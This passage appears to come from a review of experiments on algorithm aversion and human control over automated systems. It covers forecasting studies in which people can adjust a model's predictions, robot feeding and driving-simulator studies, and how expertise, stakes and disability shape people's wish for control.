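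In the first study, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model if they had to accept its predictions unchanged. If they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points, 76% chose it. If they could overrule it completely, but only in 10 of the 20 cases, 73% chose it.

The second study, with 816 people, varied the size of the adjustment. When people couldn't change the model's predictions, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by either 10 or 5 points and 68% when they could adjust them by only 2. Even perfect use of a 2-point adjustment would have reduced the average error only to about 15.5. People seemed to want some control, but the amount hardly mattered. In a third study, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied and, after learning how well they had done, more willing to use it again.

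Later experiments support the main result. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals. When people had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 51% chose to use it, compared with 74% when they could change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference.

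*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (2021) also confirmed that letting people change an algorithm's results helps, but found that giving them a say in its design helped much less. This suggests that people want to be able to correct a particular answer that looks wrong, which a say in the design doesn't let them do.

Letting people adjust the model's predictions improved accuracy in these experiments because it persuaded more of them to use a good model. In Bohlen and colleagues' study, the average error was 128 bicycles when people had to either use the predictions unchanged or not use them, 110 when they could adjust them slightly, and 100 when everyone saw them and could change them freely. The model's own average error was about 80, so using its predictions unchanged would probably have worked best if people had been willing.

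When people have to use a recommendation anyway, letting them adjust it can reduce accuracy. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people chose between predictions from an algorithm and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. When they couldn't change the prediction, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. The right to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points and made people more confident, but their changes made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to change the predictions with the largest errors, where a correction would have helped most.

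The increase of 7 points is much smaller than in the other experiments, but Sele and Chugunova's participants could adjust the human's predictions too, so the right to adjust didn't give the algorithm an advantage over the human. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were more willing to use another person's forecasts if they could change them. People's apparent dislike of algorithms may therefore be partly a dislike of being bound by any judgment but their own.

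### A say, or whatever works?

If people mainly want a say in decisions, they should accept a machine more readily when they have more authority over it, even if it performs no better. If they mainly want good results, their ratings should depend on performance, regardless of who decides.

Most experiments on robots and cars can't separate these explanations. In Gombolay and colleagues' study, the team got faster as the robot gained authority. In the Karlsruhe driving simulator, drivers were more satisfied when their trips were faster, but the faster designs were also the ones that let both partners influence the outcome.

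The forecasting experiments come closer, since the model was equally accurate whether or not people could change its predictions. They show that having a say matters in its own right, at least when people first decide whether to use a machine. But it also affects how well people think the machine works. In Dietvorst and colleagues' third study, people who could adjust the model were more likely to believe it predicted better than they did.

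Performance matters too. Collier and colleagues cite a 2013 study suggesting that how much help people want from a robot depends on how well it guesses their intentions. But in a 2017 study they also cite, people who could set the strength of assistance themselves didn't choose the best-performing setting, even after trying it.

Effort is a third factor. Douglas and colleagues' participants preferred the automatic mode even though it delivered wrong items in 5 of 15 trials, compared with 2 of 15 in the shared mode. With so few trials, that difference could be chance, and the meal was simulated, so participants didn't have to eat the wrong items. Still, the automatic mode's obvious advantages were speed and ease.

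These results fit together if people want to be able to correct an outcome but don't want the work of making every decision. That would favour designs in which the machine proposes a complete plan and the person can edit it. A more controlled version of the Lego experiment could test this by giving every team the same schedule and letting only some participants change it. If those participants were happier than the others even when they changed nothing, being able to change the schedule would explain the difference.

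Such a result would also let designers gain acceptance while giving people little control. A 2-point adjustment attracted almost as many people as a 10-point one, although it could correct only a fifth as much. A car maker could similarly offer a setting that makes drivers feel in charge but is too weak to prevent a crash when the software is wrong. High acceptance is therefore poor evidence that people have enough authority to correct the machine.

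### Expertise, stakes and disability

Experts tend to rely on algorithms less than non-experts do. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. In Tse and colleagues' study, experienced participants also relied less on the algorithm, whether it was good or bad. In a 2009 survey cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms when making predictions about patients.

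Professionals may also override a machine to protect their reputations. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a worker who wants to appear skilled. If only highly skilled workers overrode the algorithm, overriding it would prove a worker's skill, so less skilled workers have a reason to override it too, even when it is more accurate than they are. This could matter in a hospital or a cockpit, where colleagues notice who defers to the machine. It is less likely to explain the behavior of Dietvorst and colleagues' online participants, who had no employer to impress.

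Higher stakes may make people more reluctant to hand over decisions. Bohlen and colleagues cite research in which ethical concerns increased resistance to algorithms in high-risk decisions. Their own participants could lose at most a £5 bonus, and Dietvorst and colleagues' online participants a dollar or less, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether a patient facing surgery would be satisfied with being allowed to make small adjustments.

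For disabled people, using a robot may be part of living independently, so they may value control even when it takes more effort. Collier and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks. Those who steered it manually worked harder but were more satisfied on average than those who used full automation. In a 2020 study of robots that help people eat, users with mobility impairments also tended to prefer modes that gave them more control but required more effort.

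Full automation may also harm people physically. Lakhnati and colleagues cite a study that found it may discourage people with motor impairments from using the abilities they still have. For example, someone who relies on a robot to eat faster could become less able to feed themselves.

Douglas and colleagues studied healthy participants, and Collier and colleagues recruited from a broad population, so neither study can settle what disabled users would prefer. Preferences also differ among disabled people. Someone who can move a joystick comfortably may want to steer, while someone who has to give every command through an unreliable brain signal may prefer to choose the meal and leave the rest to the robot.
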